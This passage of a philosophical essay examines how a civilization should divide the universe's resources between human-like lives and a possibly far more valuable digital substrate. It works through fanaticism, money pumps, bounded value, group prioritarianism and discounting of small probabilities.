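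In the one-in-ten-thousand case, suppose the universe is divided into 10,000 equal regions. In the uniform plan, a civilization fills all of them with the same substrate, which has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a moral weight of 1,000,000 and otherwise has a weight of 0.01. In the varied plan, it fills each region with a different substrate, knowing that exactly one has a weight of 1,000,000 and the rest 0.01, and that each is equally likely to be the valuable one.

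The minds in any given region have the same prospects under both plans, so by Anteriority the plans are equally good. Under the varied plan, one region is certain to have the high weight, which guarantees an average of about 100 per unit of resource across the universe. If value adds up, that is better than a universe of human-like lives. The uniform plan must therefore be better too, even though it has a 99.99% chance of going badly. Maximizing expected value leads to the same conclusion, but here we reach it without assuming that we should maximize expected value.

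The argument fits super-beneficiaries better than super-patients, because it treats a mind's weight as part of how good that mind's life is for it. It also requires us to identify the same individual across possible worlds. We can usually do that for people who already exist, but it isn't clear that the mind one substrate would produce in a region is the same individual as the mind another substrate would produce there.

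A person who dislikes the gamble may also feel that Anteriority ignores her concern that the uniform plan will almost certainly fail, while the varied plan cannot. If she cares about the chance that the universe as a whole goes well, she has a clear reason to prefer the varied plan, and Anteriority rules that reason out from the start.

Anteriority also leads to a contradiction when there are infinitely many possibilities. Someone flips a coin until it lands tails, and each flip brings a new group of people into existence: one person at the first flip, 10 at the second, 100 at the third, and so on. Under the good plan, the group created at the last flip has happy lives and all the earlier groups have equally unhappy ones. The bad plan swaps these outcomes. If the game ends on the third flip, the good plan produces 100 happy people and 11 unhappy ones, and the bad plan produces 11 happy people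 and 100 unhappy ones.

The last group always outnumbers all the earlier ones combined, so the good plan is certain to produce more happiness than misery and the bad plan is certain to produce more misery. But whenever a group comes into existence, the game is as likely to stop there as to continue, so everyone has the same chances under both plans. Anteriority implies that the plans are equally good, even though the good plan is certain to turn out better.

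A defender can limit Anteriority to cases with finitely many possibilities, including the case of the 10,000 regions. Critics reply that the reasoning behind the principle isn't specific to finite cases, so if it fails in infinite ones, we have less reason to trust it anywhere.

### The St. Petersburg game

Fanaticism also has trouble with infinite cases. The classic example is the St. Petersburg game, the coin-flipping procedure that determines the amounts in Chalmers's envelopes. The prize starts at $2 and doubles with each additional flip. Because the prizes double as their probabilities halve, each possible ending adds $1 to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite. A gambler who maximizes expected money should pay any finite price to play.

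The traditional answer to the St. Petersburg paradox, that money matters less to people the more they have, fails on a linear view when the prizes are amounts of value. In the St. Petersburg game, the chance of winning at least a given prize halves each time the prize doubles, which is a power law with a = 1. A civilization whose credences about the weight of a substrate follow this pattern in effect faces the same problem, even if no one flips a coin.

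Fanatics who reject expected value face the same problem. Fanaticism implies that for any prize, there is another so large that even a small chance of it is better than the first prize for certain. We can therefore choose a series of prizes in which a 1/4 chance of the second is better than a sure first prize, a 1/8 chance of the third is better than a sure second prize, and so on. If a game awards the first prize with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on forever, a fanatic would rather give back whatever she wins and play again.

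### A money pump for fanatics

A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone, acting on her own preferences, to a result certainly worse than one she could have had. Fanatics are vulnerable to a money pump based on the St. Petersburg game.

Suppose the prizes are galaxies of human-like lives, and a civilization can choose between two tickets that depend on the same coin. The plain ticket awards one galaxy more than the standard St. Petersburg prize. The improved ticket awards two more, and after seeing what it has won, the civilization may exchange its winnings for a new standard game with a different coin.

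A fanatical civilization can foresee that if it takes the improved ticket, any winnings will be finite, so it will prefer to exchange them for the fresh game. Taking the improved ticket therefore amounts to taking a standard game. The plain ticket is better than that by one galaxy, so the civilization takes the plain ticket. If it had taken the improved ticket and refused the exchange, it would have had one galaxy more however the coin landed.

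The civilization could avoid the loss by deciding in advance to refuse the exchange and sticking to that decision. This works if it can bind itself, for instance by destroying its means of making the exchange. If it can't, it must refuse an exchange it now thinks is worth making, only because it once planned to refuse. It is hard to see why it should follow the old plan when it has made no mistake since.

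Another reply is that the problem comes from the game's infinite expected prize. If the game stops after at most 40 flips and pays 2⁴⁰ galaxies to anyone who gets that far, its expected prize is only 41 galaxies. A maximizer would exchange winnings of 32 galaxies or fewer and keep winnings of 64 or more, so the improved ticket would be worth taking and the certain loss would disappear. Many principles that work well in finite cases fail in infinite ones, so a fanatic may say that nobody can avoid every trap that involves infinity.

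This reply protects the verdicts in the two cases. Each has one possible high weight, and a civilization that learned it had won a weight of 1,000,000 would not want to gamble again for an expected weight of 100. But the reply does not protect the general thesis. The limit on the size of the reachable universe does not help either, because the troublesome credences are about how much a unit of resource can matter. A maximizer who sets no upper limit on that amount can still face the pump, and setting a limit on value means giving up fanaticism. Others conclude that more than one attitude to long shots is rational.

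### Would a fanatic stop at the substrate?

A fanatic who is ready to convert the universe into the substrate should first check whether another use of resources has a higher expected weight. A use with a one-in-a-billion chance of a weight of 10¹⁵ has an expected weight of a million, 10,000 times the substrate's. Once tiny credences count in full, there are plenty of stranger candidates.

Some simple versions of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics imply that certain quantum events split the universe in two. On a crude way of counting, each split doubles everything of value, so a thousand successive splits would multiply the value of the universe by about 10³⁰¹. Someone with a credence of only one in a quintillion in this picture would still expect the splits to multiply value by about 10²⁸³. The choice between the substrate and human-like lives would hardly matter compared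 with the choice to run more quantum experiments.

If there is any chance that religious faith brings eternal happiness, an infinite payoff, then converting one person has a higher expected value than any finite universe of substrate. The same is true of Wilkinson's positronium research. A fanatic also has reason to fund research into possibilities that nobody has thought of yet, because the search might turn up something better. The recommendation to give everything to the substrate therefore holds only if human-like lives are the sole alternative.

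Defenders can reply that critics count the enormous payoffs for eccentric projects but forget to count them for sensible ones. If physics allows endless computation, a large and stable civilization is more likely to discover how to achieve it than one that commits all its resources to an early guess. If the universe is splitting, it may do so at the same rate whatever we do. Some religions promise rewards for acts that others say will be punished, so some of their effects on expected value may cancel.

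These replies make the fanatic's projects look less foolish, but they give little reason to turn galaxies into substrate. A civilization that accepted them would put its resources into surviving, learning and looking for larger payoffs. If the payoffs were finite and a thousand galaxies of research gave it nearly all the available chance of success, it might do better to turn the remaining galaxies into substrate. If the payoffs were infinite, it would put every galaxy that raised the chance of success, however slightly, into research.

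Wilkinson accepts this implication and concludes that any chance, however small, of an infinite moral gain is better than a certain modest gain. Someone can avoid it if she gives no credence to infinite payoffs and her credences fall more than tenfold for each tenfold rise in the payoff, because expected value then eventually stops rising as payoffs grow. Everyone else who defends the substrate by appeal to expected value has to explain why a larger but less likely payoff should not take priority over it.

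### Leaving something for humans

When the substrate has the higher expected value, strict maximization leaves nothing for existing people. Shulman and Bostrom note that a simple utilitarian should transfer all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. They compare three policies, which the table applies to the one-in-ten-thousand case, using a scale on which a universe filled with human-like lives has a value of 1.

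| Policy | Value if the substrate's weight is 1,000,000 | Value if its weight is 0.01 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything to the substrate | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 100.01 |
| 99.99% to the substrate, 0.01% to humans | 999,900 | 0.0101 | 100.00 |

For a total utilitarian, giving humans 0.01% of the universe lowers expected value by about 0.01%. This protects the people who receive those galaxies, but it barely protects the value of the universe. If the substrate has a low weight, which is 99.99% likely, the total rises only from 0.01 to 0.0101 of the value of a universe of human-like lives. To be sure of at least half that value, the civilization would have to set aside about half the galaxies and give up about half the expected value.

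Someone who maximizes expected value needs a reason to make even a small concession. The reasons Shulman and Bostrom suggest include hedging against moral error, respecting a plurality of moral views, and gaining the practical advantages of compromise. The last can persuade even a strict maximizer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that supporters of the substrate get everything and a 50% chance that humans do. If offering humans 0.01% would raise the supporters' chance of success to above about 50.005%, they should make the offer.

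Shulman and Bostrom think such an arrangement would be harder to maintain than to design, because digital minds might come to outnumber and outpace the humans whose share it protects. A substrate without memory or the ability to plan could not itself break the agreement. But its supporters could still be in charge, and they would believe that two million galaxies would be worth 100 times as much if they took them back.

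## Limits on how much value there can be

The supporters would want those two million galaxies back because, on a linear view, a gain counts just as much however much value the universe already holds. Someone who rejects this can argue that there is a limit to how much value is possible. The limit might apply to a single mind, to a unit of resource, or to everything a civilization brings about, and our two cases come out very differently depending on which it is.

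### A cap on a single mind

People who hold that humans have full moral status already accept one kind of cap, since they think no being's interests can count for more than ours. A stronger cap would limit every mind's moral weight to at most 1, however intense its experiences.

Whether the cap helps depends on where the substrate's value comes from. In the one-in-ten-thousand case, the weight of 1,000,000 per unit of resource might come from one enormous mind that uses as much matter and energy as a human-like life. The cap then cuts the weight to 1, the expected weight falls to about 0.01, and every galaxy goes to human-like lives. The weight might instead come from a million small minds, each with the value of a human and using a millionth of the resources. The cap then changes nothing, and engineers who knew about the cap would build the small minds.

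Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, gives an example with no uncertainty about the minds, in which the resources for one happy human could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much well-being. Someone who sees no value in well-being above the human maximum should still prefer the ten, because ten lives at the maximum are better than one. If she repeats the swap until no humans are left, she will think each step was an improvement.

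To apply the cap, we also have to count minds. In the hedonium Bostrom described, many minds share most of their machinery, so it may be hard to tell whether a computer holds one mind or a trillion.

### A cap on a unit of resource

Capping the value that a unit of matter and energy can produce avoids the counting problem. If the cap is C, the expected weight in the one-in-ten-thousand case is C/10,000 + 0.01, which is below 1 only if C is below about 9,900. In the one-in-ten case, it is C/10 + 0.009, which is below 1 only if C is below about 10.

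Value is still linear in resources under this kind of cap, so the civilization still gives all its galaxies to one use. In the one-in-ten-thousand case, all 20 billion go to human-like lives if the cap is 9,000, and to the substrate if it is 11,000. A cap of 1,000 changes the allocation in that case but not in the one-in-ten case.

Reversing both verdicts would require believing that no arrangement of matter could ever be ten times as good per unit as flourishing human-like lives, which is a strong claim. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so if human-like lives have bodies like ours, keeping only the brain would make up much of the tenfold difference.

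There may well be some cap. If significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation, as Bostrom and Shulman propose, then the energy needed for computation would limit how much experience a unit of resource can support. But nobody knows where that limit lies, and this uncertainty brings back the original problem. Suppose someone in the one-in-ten-thousand case is 99% sure that the cap is 100 and thinks there is a 1% chance that there is no cap below a million. Her expected weight is 1.02, so she should convert everything.

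### A ceiling on total value

A ceiling on total value makes each further gain count for less as the total grows. A simple formula with this property is

u(v) = v/(v + K),

where v is the total value that the civilization produces, and v = 1 is the reachable universe filled with human-like lives. The civilization maximizes the expected value of u instead of the expected value of v. As v grows, u approaches 1 but never reaches it. The constant K sets how quickly this happens, because u is exactly 1/2 when v equals K.

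Let x be the share of galaxies that goes to the substrate, p the credence in its high weight, and W that weight. The civilization gets 1 + (W − 1)x with probability p, and 1 − 0.99x otherwise. At the best share, the expected gain from converting one more galaxy equals the expected loss. The slope of u is K/(v + K)², so solving for x gives

x = (r − 1)(1 + K) / (W − 1 + 0.99r), where r = √[p(W − 1) / (0.99(1 − p))].

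If the formula gives a number above 1, every galaxy goes to the substrate. The value of r is about 10 in both cases, so the difference between them comes almost entirely from W.

| K | Score of a universe of human-like lives | Best share for the substrate, one-in-ten-thousand case | Best share for the substrate, one-in-ten case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.0018% | 1.9% |
| 100 | about 1/100 | 0.09% | 96% |
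| 10,000 | about 1/10,000 | 9% | 100% |
| 1 billion | about 1/1,000,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

With K = 1, the substrate gets about 360,000 galaxies in the one-in-ten-thousand case and 380 million in the one-in-ten case. If the substrate has its high weight, either allocation would produce 19 or 20 times the value of a human-like universe. This would bring u to about 0.95, so converting more galaxies could add little. Converting everything would have an expected u of only 0.01 in the first case and 0.11 in the second, compared with a sure 0.5 for human-like lives.

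For a civilization with K = 100, a one-in-ten chance of a thousandfold weight is worth nearly all its galaxies, but a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a millionfold weight is worth fewer than one in a thousand. Most people will find this more sensible than treating the two chances alike, as maximizing expected value requires.

The ceiling's exact position matters only within a certain range. Lowering K from 1 toward zero reduces the substrate's share by no more than half. Raising K has a much larger effect, and the substrate gets everything once K reaches about 104 in the one-in-ten case or 110,000 in the one-in-ten-thousand case. So someone who thinks a universe of human-like lives would get at least halfway to the ceiling doesn't need an exact figure. If she thinks it would get only a millionth of the way, the ceiling makes no difference in either case.

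Whatever K is, the substrate gets some galaxies as long as its expected weight is above 1. But if value has a ceiling of v = 1, which the civilization can reach by filling the universe with human-like lives, the substrate gets nothing.

The formula also protects human-like lives only because the substrate's weight is uncertain. A civilization that knew the weight was 1,000,000 would convert everything at any K, because u always rises with v.

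### What could fix the position of the ceiling

Defenders of an upper limit on value usually begin by arguing that it lets them refuse certain gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, living on Earth or beyond. On a linear view, a guarantee of this utopia is much worse than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction, because the near-best future would use billions of galaxies. Many people would rather give up the linear view than accept the gamble.

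A second argument for bounding utility is that a bound protects people from exploitation. In the puzzle Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. If your utility is unbounded, he can always name a reward large enough to outweigh your doubts. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a post on bounded utility functions, recommends a bound for this reason.

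How much protection the limit gives depends on K. At K = 1, a civilization that expects a universe of human-like lives would give up at most about 40,000 galaxies for a one-in-a-million chance of any reward, however large. At K = 1 billion, it would give up all 20 billion.

These arguments support having a ceiling but give little guidance on where to set it. One response is to treat u as an attitude to risk. Someone can think that each new happy life adds as much value as the one before, and still care more about securing a good universe than about the chance of an immense one. K then describes how cautious she is, and reasonable people may differ about that, as they do about how much insurance to buy. But if the ceiling is on value itself, we need to know why the last happy life adds less than the first.

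In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill (2026) presents a theory, developed with Tarsney, on which variety matters. He objects that on many other theories, the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to make endless copies of a few kinds of being. In a follow-up post, *The Saturation View: Some Responses*, he explains that each near-duplicate of an existing life or experience adds less value than the last, and that their total value approaches a bound. If we filled the universe with identical blissful computers, the value of that one kind of experience would come close to its bound, and the remaining galaxies would add almost nothing.

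This limit is more principled because it follows from a claim about what is valuable. It also constrains the value of the substrate more than that of human-like lives, which vary widely. But a designer could make the substrate varied too. The value it could then produce depends on how many kinds of bliss there are and how alike two experiences must be to count as near-duplicates, so the theory's ceiling is vague if either of these is vague.

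A reader commenting on the newsletter of Forethought, which published the essay, asked why there should be a hard ceiling, since a logarithm also gives diminishing returns but grows without limit. The reader worried that an unbounded function would still allow the unwelcome trades and only increase the number of lives they require, so that 10ⁿ barely happy lives, instead of n, could outweigh a utopia.

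In our two cases, a logarithm gives surprisingly moderate advice. If the civilization maximizes the expected logarithm of v, the best share for the substrate is

x = p/0.99 − (1 − p)/(W − 1),

which is 0.01% in the one-in-ten-thousand case and 10% in the one-in-ten case. The share is almost equal to the credence, and it would stay close to it however large W became.

The reader's worry is justified when the civilization must convert all of its galaxies or none. It should then convert them all if the high weight exceeds 10¹⁸ in the one-in-ten case, or 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁸ in the one-in-ten-thousand case. Even with logarithmic value, a small chance of a high enough weight can justify converting everything, but only at weights far beyond those in our cases.

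### Diminishing returns for each group

Hong wants to show that someone who cares only about well-being can still object to replacing humanity. Replacing one human with ten super-beneficiaries raises both total and average well-being. It is also an improvement under prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, because adding ten excellent lives still outweighs losing one good life.

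Hong's solution is to apply diminishing returns to each group's total well-being instead of to each individual's. In one of his examples, the choice is between a nature reserve that would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of well-being each per year and a shopping mall that would give 1,000 people 1 extra unit each. The mall produces twice as much well-being, but many people would choose the reserve. His explanation is that polar bears as a group are much worse off than humans, so well-being counts for more when it goes to them.

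If super-beneficiaries have a total well-being of S and humans have a total of H, the value of the outcome is

g(S) + g(H),

where g rises more and more slowly. Suppose super-beneficiaries use resources 1,000 times as efficiently as humans, and g is the square root. The best division then gives humans about 0.1% of all resources. At 10,000 times the efficiency, humans get 0.01%, the share that Shulman and Bostrom suggested. If g is a logarithm, each group gets half, whatever the difference in efficiency.

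Unlike the ceiling on total value, this view reserves some resources for humans even when everyone is certain that the super-beneficiaries matter more. Hong deliberately sets aside uncertainty about whether AI systems have well-being, so to apply his view to our two cases, we have to decide when to take the square root.

If we take the square root of each group's expected well-being, the substrate gets 99% of the galaxies in both cases, because its expected weight is about 100 in both. If we instead take the square root of the well-being that each possibility would produce and then average the results, the substrate gets 3.8% in the one-in-ten-thousand case and 91% in the one-in-ten case. The second method makes the civilization more cautious because it applies diminishing returns to the very large but unlikely amount of well-being before averaging.

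Both methods treat the substrate as a group that already exists and has a claim to a share. Hong doesn't think we have a reason to create new groups. If we did, we could improve the world by splitting an existing one. Suppose a society has 1,000 units of well-being, and it oppresses its bald members slightly, so that they become a separate group with 499 units and the rest of the society has 500. If the value of each group's well-being is its square root, the total value would rise from 31.6 to 44.7.

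To avoid this, Hong holds that worlds containing different groups are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. On this view, a civilization that has not built the substrate has no reason of this kind either to build it or to refrain. Once the substrate exists, the two groups should share, and letting humanity die out would make things worse.

Whether the view favors replacement depends on what counts as a group. If each individual is a separate group, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if all minds belong to one group, it becomes a standard theory such as total utilitarianism, both of which favor replacement. Hong suggests that a distinction matters when it helps explain large differences in well-being. This would put humans and super-beneficiaries in separate groups, but he does not offer a complete theory.

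Hong also accepts some awkward results. In one case, a resource could either double the well-being of everyone in an astronomically large population whose lives are barely worth living, or add one royal with a merely okay life to a handful of fabulously well-off royals. If g rises slowly enough, the view implies that adding the royal is better. Hong thinks a view that always favored the large population would be no better for us, since it might require giving everything to insects.

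### Better for nobody

A ceiling on total value conflicts with Anteriority. Under Anteriority, the uniform plan (one substrate in all 10,000 regions) and the varied plan (a different substrate in each region) are equally good, because every possible mind has the same prospects under both. But under the ceiling with K = 1, the uniform plan has an expected u of 0.01 and the varied plan has a u of 0.99.

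Because the gap is so large, the civilization would accept losses to get the varied plan. If every experience under that plan were only half as good, its u would still be 0.98, so the civilization would choose it over the uniform plan even though every possible mind would have worse prospects. In a talk abstract published by the Australian National University, the philosopher Petra Kosonen writes that standard versions of expected utility theory imply that utility is bounded, and that combining a bound with total utilitarianism sometimes means choosing options that are better for nobody and worse for some.

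This matters most to people who care about total well-being because they care about each individual. The forum post *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* argues that anyone who applies a bounded function to total welfare has given up the principles that support the main arguments for utilitarianism. Someone who prefers the varied plan because she cares how the universe as a whole turns out can accept this, but she is no longer judging outcomes only by how they affect the individuals in them.

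### Small probabilities near the ceiling

Beckstead and Thomas point out that views that limit how much value there can be tend to require extreme risk aversion and still recommend some gambles that are unlikely to succeed. The formula shows both effects.

Suppose K = 1 and a civilization is certain to produce 1,000 times the value of a human-like universe, so its u is slightly more than 0.999. It would turn down a gamble with a 99.9% chance of any greater amount and a 0.1% chance of nothing, because the expected u of that gamble cannot exceed 0.999.

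Suppose a civilization has a 99% chance of filling the universe with human-like lives and a 1% chance of going extinct first. It can either double the value of those lives or reduce the risk of extinction. If the filled universe has a value of 1, the doubling adds 0.99 in expected value, while removing the risk entirely adds only 0.01, so a maximizer of expected value would choose the doubling.

With K = 0.01, a universe of human-like lives has a u of 0.990. Doubling its value raises u only to 0.995, which is slightly less good than cutting the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. If K is a millionth, reducing that risk by about 1 in 2 million is as good as doubling the universe's value. The closer a civilization expects to be to the ceiling, the less it gains from improvements, and the more its decisions depend on small changes in the risk of losing what it already expects.

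A ceiling limits how much a tiny chance of an enormous prize can matter, which is enough to change the verdicts in our two cases. But it does not protect against small probabilities in general. Someone who adopts a ceiling to avoid sacrificing sure benefits for minute changes in risk will sometimes have to make such sacrifices anyway, even where expected value would not require them.

### Goods and bads, together or apart

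So far the formula has covered only good outcomes. A large civilization will probably also contain some suffering, and there are two ways to include it. We could subtract the bads from the goods and apply u to the result (joint aggregation), or apply u to the goods and the bads separately and then subtract (separate aggregation). Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of goods and 1 of bads to one with 5 units of goods and no bads. With K = 1, joint aggregation gives the first future 0.90 and the second 0.83, while separate aggregation gives them 0.41 and 0.83.

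They find problems with both methods if the ceiling is low enough for a common-sense utopia to be mostly great. Suppose a star system of happy people gets halfway to the ceiling. On joint aggregation, a million galaxies of flourishing and a million galaxies of equally weighty suffering cancel out to zero. Adding a single happy star system then turns a future no better than extinction into one that achieves half of all possible value.

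If goods and bads are aggregated separately, the same ceiling makes suffering enormously important. If a civilization filled all of the roughly 2 × 10²¹ star systems in the reachable universe with flourishing, except for one star system's worth of suffering, the goods would score almost 1 and the bads a half, so the suffering would remove half the achievable value. A second star system's worth of suffering would leave only a third.

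The calculation for separate aggregation assumes that the badness of an outcome also approaches a limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill think any meaningful limit on badness is implausible. Suppose K = 1 and a universe's suffering is 1,000 times as bad as a human-like universe is good. With separate aggregation, making the suffering a trillion times worse lowers the score by at most 0.001, so adding 0.2% of a human-like universe would outweigh that loss. With joint aggregation, the civilization would accept a 50% chance of making the suffering a trillion times worse for a 50% chance of cutting it by slightly more than half.

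If near-duplicates of a good experience add less and less value, as the Saturation View holds, near-duplicates of torture may likewise add less and less disvalue. But torture is no less bad for its victim because others elsewhere have suffered similarly. *The reified referent*, a post responding to MacAskill, warns that valuing variety could push a civilization toward a wider range of good and bad experiences, which is dangerous for anyone who cares more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness.

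### Minds that might suffer enormously

Most of the reasons to think some minds might have extreme moral weight apply to suffering as well as happiness. If a unit of matter can support a million minds, those minds could be miserable. So could a mind whose experiences are a million times as intense as ours, or whose moral status is a million times as high.

Suppose a civilization has filled the universe with human-like lives and is considering using 1% of its resources to run simple digital workers. Their work would make the other 99% of the universe 2% more valuable. The workers probably feel nothing, but there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that they suffer with a weight of 1,000,000 per unit of resource.

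To compare the options, we need a value for negative totals. With a floor, we can use v/(|v| + K), which approaches −1 as v falls. Without a floor, we can use v/K, a straight line with the slope that u has at zero. The table uses joint aggregation and K = 1, and an empty universe has a value of 0 on every row.

| View | Without the workers | With the workers |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling and no floor | 1 | 0.01 |
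| Ceiling and floor | 0.5 | 0.502 |
| Ceiling but no floor | 0.5 | −0.50 |

For someone who maximizes expected value, the one-in-ten-thousand chance of suffering cancels almost everything good in the universe, so she would not run the workers. If value has both a ceiling and a floor, she would run them for a small improvement, because the worst outcome counts for only −1. If value has a ceiling but no floor, a universe with the workers is worse than an empty one.

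A view without a floor can favor extinction even when nobody plans to build such minds. Suppose the only options are an empty universe and one that will almost certainly contain only human-like lives, but has a small chance of containing suffering a million times as bad as those lives are good. On a linear view, the empty universe is better if that chance is above one in a million. With a ceiling at K = 1 and no floor, the threshold falls to one in 2 million, and at K = 0.01 it falls to about one in 100 million.

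Lowering the ceiling on value limits how much good can offset the suffering, while the suffering still counts in full. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that such views may therefore favor human extinction. The conclusion would change if someone else could create the suffering after humans went extinct, since humanity might be able to prevent it if it survived.

A small credence that the substrate suffers also changes the two main cases. Suppose the substrate is a hundredth as likely to have an extremely bad weight as an extremely good one of the same size. In the one-in-ten-thousand case, it then has a one-in-a-million chance of a weight of −1,000,000. This lowers its expected weight only from about 100 to 99, so someone who maximizes expected value would still convert everything.

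With a ceiling at K = 1 and no floor, the substrate's best share falls from 0.0018% to 0.0007% in the one-in-ten-thousand case, and from 1.9% to 0.7% in the one-in-ten case. In both cases, converting everything to the substrate would be worse than leaving the universe empty.

Without a limit on how bad things can be, the problem of heavy tails also returns on the negative side. If credence in extreme suffering falls only tenfold for each tenfold rise in its weight, building any mind that might suffer this way has infinite expected badness. If the good is capped, it cannot offset this, however high the cap. Someone with these credences should therefore refuse to run even one of the digital workers, whatever their work would achieve.

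## Giving small probabilities less weight

A ceiling on value limits how much an unlikely outcome can add to expected value. Someone who thinks value has no ceiling can instead give small probabilities less weight than expected value does, most simply by counting them as zero. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces small-probability discounting to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 as a solution to the St. Petersburg paradox. A gambler who ignores very long runs of coin flips calculates a finite expected prize and will pay only a modest sum to play.

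### Where to set the threshold

Discounting small probabilities requires a threshold below which they are ignored. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) reports three proposals. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk that reasonable people usually ignore. Condorcet, a mathematician of the same period, chose 1 in 144,768. This was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, and he thought it would worry nobody. Bradley Monton's threshold is far lower, at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, between the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row and the chance of tossing 51.

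Suppose a civilization adopts a threshold of 1 in 1,000, which is higher than any of these. In the one-in-ten-thousand case, it ignores the possibility that the substrate has a weight of 1,000,000, so the expected weight falls from about 100 to 0.01 and the civilization gives every galaxy to human-like lives. Buffon's threshold equals the probability in this case, so the expected weight stays at about 100 if the rule ignores only probabilities below the threshold, but falls to 0.01 if it also ignores those equal to it. Condorcet's and Monton's thresholds are lower, so under either one the civilization gives every galaxy to the substrate.

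No proposed threshold affects the one-in-ten case. A threshold high enough to affect it would also imply that a patient should ignore an infection that kills one person in ten.

Monton thinks that we ought to ignore tiny probabilities, partly because we live only once, and that each of us may choose the threshold, within reason. Kosonen finds this flexibility reasonable for personal preferences but less so for the question of which prospects are better. Two people who accept Monton's view could choose different thresholds and so allocate all the galaxies in opposite ways, without either making a mistake.

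Nicholas Smith holds that we may ignore tiny probabilities but don't have to. Besides his argument about margins of error, he points out that ignoring tiny probabilities gives a definite value to the Pasadena game, whose expectation is undefined. He also suggests that the permission might not cover gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. Each of our cases has only two possible weights, so under this restriction Smith's argument would not allow a civilization to ignore the one-in-ten-thousand chance.

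Beckstead and Thomas object that no threshold rules out every gamble that seems absurd without also ruling out some that don't. If the threshold is just below 1 in 2 quadrillion, someone who discounts probabilities below it but sets no upper limit on value must still give up any sure good for a 1-in-2-quadrillion chance of a sufficiently better one.

### Outcomes, states, tails and quantiles

A theory of discounting must also say what the small probabilities are probabilities of. The literature contains at least four answers.

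- **Outcomes.** The discounter ignores every outcome whose total probability is below the threshold. She scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, and then maximizes expected value.
- **States.** She ignores every state of the world whose probability is below the threshold, even if several such states lead to the same outcome.
- **Tails.** She lines up the possible outcomes from worst to best, cuts the threshold's worth of probability from each end, and averages the rest.
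- **Quantiles.** She finds the highest value that she has at least a threshold chance of reaching, and counts anything better as if it were only that good. She treats losses the same way. Kosonen calls this stochastic discounting.

With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, all four methods give the substrate an expected weight of 0.01 in the one-in-ten-thousand case. In the one-in-ten case, cutting the tails lowers the expected weight from 100 to about 99, and the other three methods leave it unchanged. The methods differ more when there are more possibilities or the credence is close to the threshold.

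### The jump at the threshold

Suppose the civilization with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 is unsure whether its credence in a weight of 1,000,000 is 1 in 1,001 or 1 in 999. At 1 in 1,001, a civilization that discounts outcomes, states or quantiles gives the substrate a weight of 0.01 and no galaxies. At 1 in 999, it gives the substrate an expected weight of about 1,000 and all 20 billion galaxies.

A strict maximizer of expected value also moves every galaxy at once, but only when the two uses are almost equally good. For the discounter, the substrate's expected weight jumps from 0.01 to 1,000 times the weight of human-like lives.

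One reply is that the threshold is vague. This makes the jump harder to locate, but the civilization still has to decide how to use the galaxies when its credence is near the threshold. Monton discusses another reply, which is to phase probabilities in so that those just above the threshold count only a little. Kosonen points out that a larger payoff can make up for the reduced probability, so someone may still give up a lot for a tiny increase in her chances of getting it.

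Cutting tails does better here. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, only the credence above that amount counts, so the expected weight rises smoothly from 0.01 as the credence passes the threshold. It reaches 1 when the credence exceeds the threshold by about one in a million. All the galaxies still switch use at once, but they switch when the two uses are equally good.

### A hypothesis in a hundred pieces

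Suppose engineers have a hundred substrate designs. The civilization has a credence of 1 in 10 that exactly one of them has a weight of 100,000 per unit of resource, and each is equally likely to be that one. All the others have a weight of 0.01. If the civilization fills a hundredth of the universe with each design, it has a one-in-ten chance of an average weight of about 1,000 and otherwise gets an average of 0.01. A maximizer of expected value would treat this the same as the one-in-ten case.

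Each design has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the good one, so a civilization that ignores states with a probability below 1 in 500 will ignore all hundred ways the plan could succeed. It ignores this combined one-in-ten chance only because its engineers listed each design's success as a separate state. The only state left is the one in which every design is nearly worthless, so all the galaxies go to human-like lives.

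Kosonen considers a repair that treats two states or outcomes as the same whenever they are equally good. This merges the hundred successes into one with a probability of 1 in 10, but small differences in value prevent the merging. Suppose the good design would have a weight of 100,001 if it were the first design, 100,002 if it were the second, and so on. No two successes are then equally good, so discounters again ignore them all. They could lower the threshold whenever every outcome falls below it, but that rule would not apply here because failure has a probability of 90%.

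If the possible weights follow a continuous distribution, such as the lognormal, each exact weight has a probability of zero. Kosonen compares this to throwing a dart at a board on which each point has a different value. The dart must land somewhere, but any probability threshold above zero would exclude every point.

Methods that work on tails or quantiles avoid the problem because they add up the probability of all outcomes at least as good as a given value. With a threshold of 1 in 500, cutting the tails leaves the hundred-design plan with an expected value of about 98. Pruss (2022) favors this kind of trimming, which removes unlikely outliers but doesn't neglect every outcome with a small probability.

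### What trimming leaves behind

Trimming does little about heavy tails, however. The table shows how many times the median the average of a lognormal is after trimming the most extreme weights at the top. (Trimming the bottom as well makes almost no difference.)

| Probability trimmed from the top | Standard deviation of two factors of ten | Standard deviation of three factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
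| None | 40,000 | 23 billion |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | 40,000 | 20 billion |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | 16,000 | 120 million |
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 7,600 | 16 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,600 | 1.55 million |

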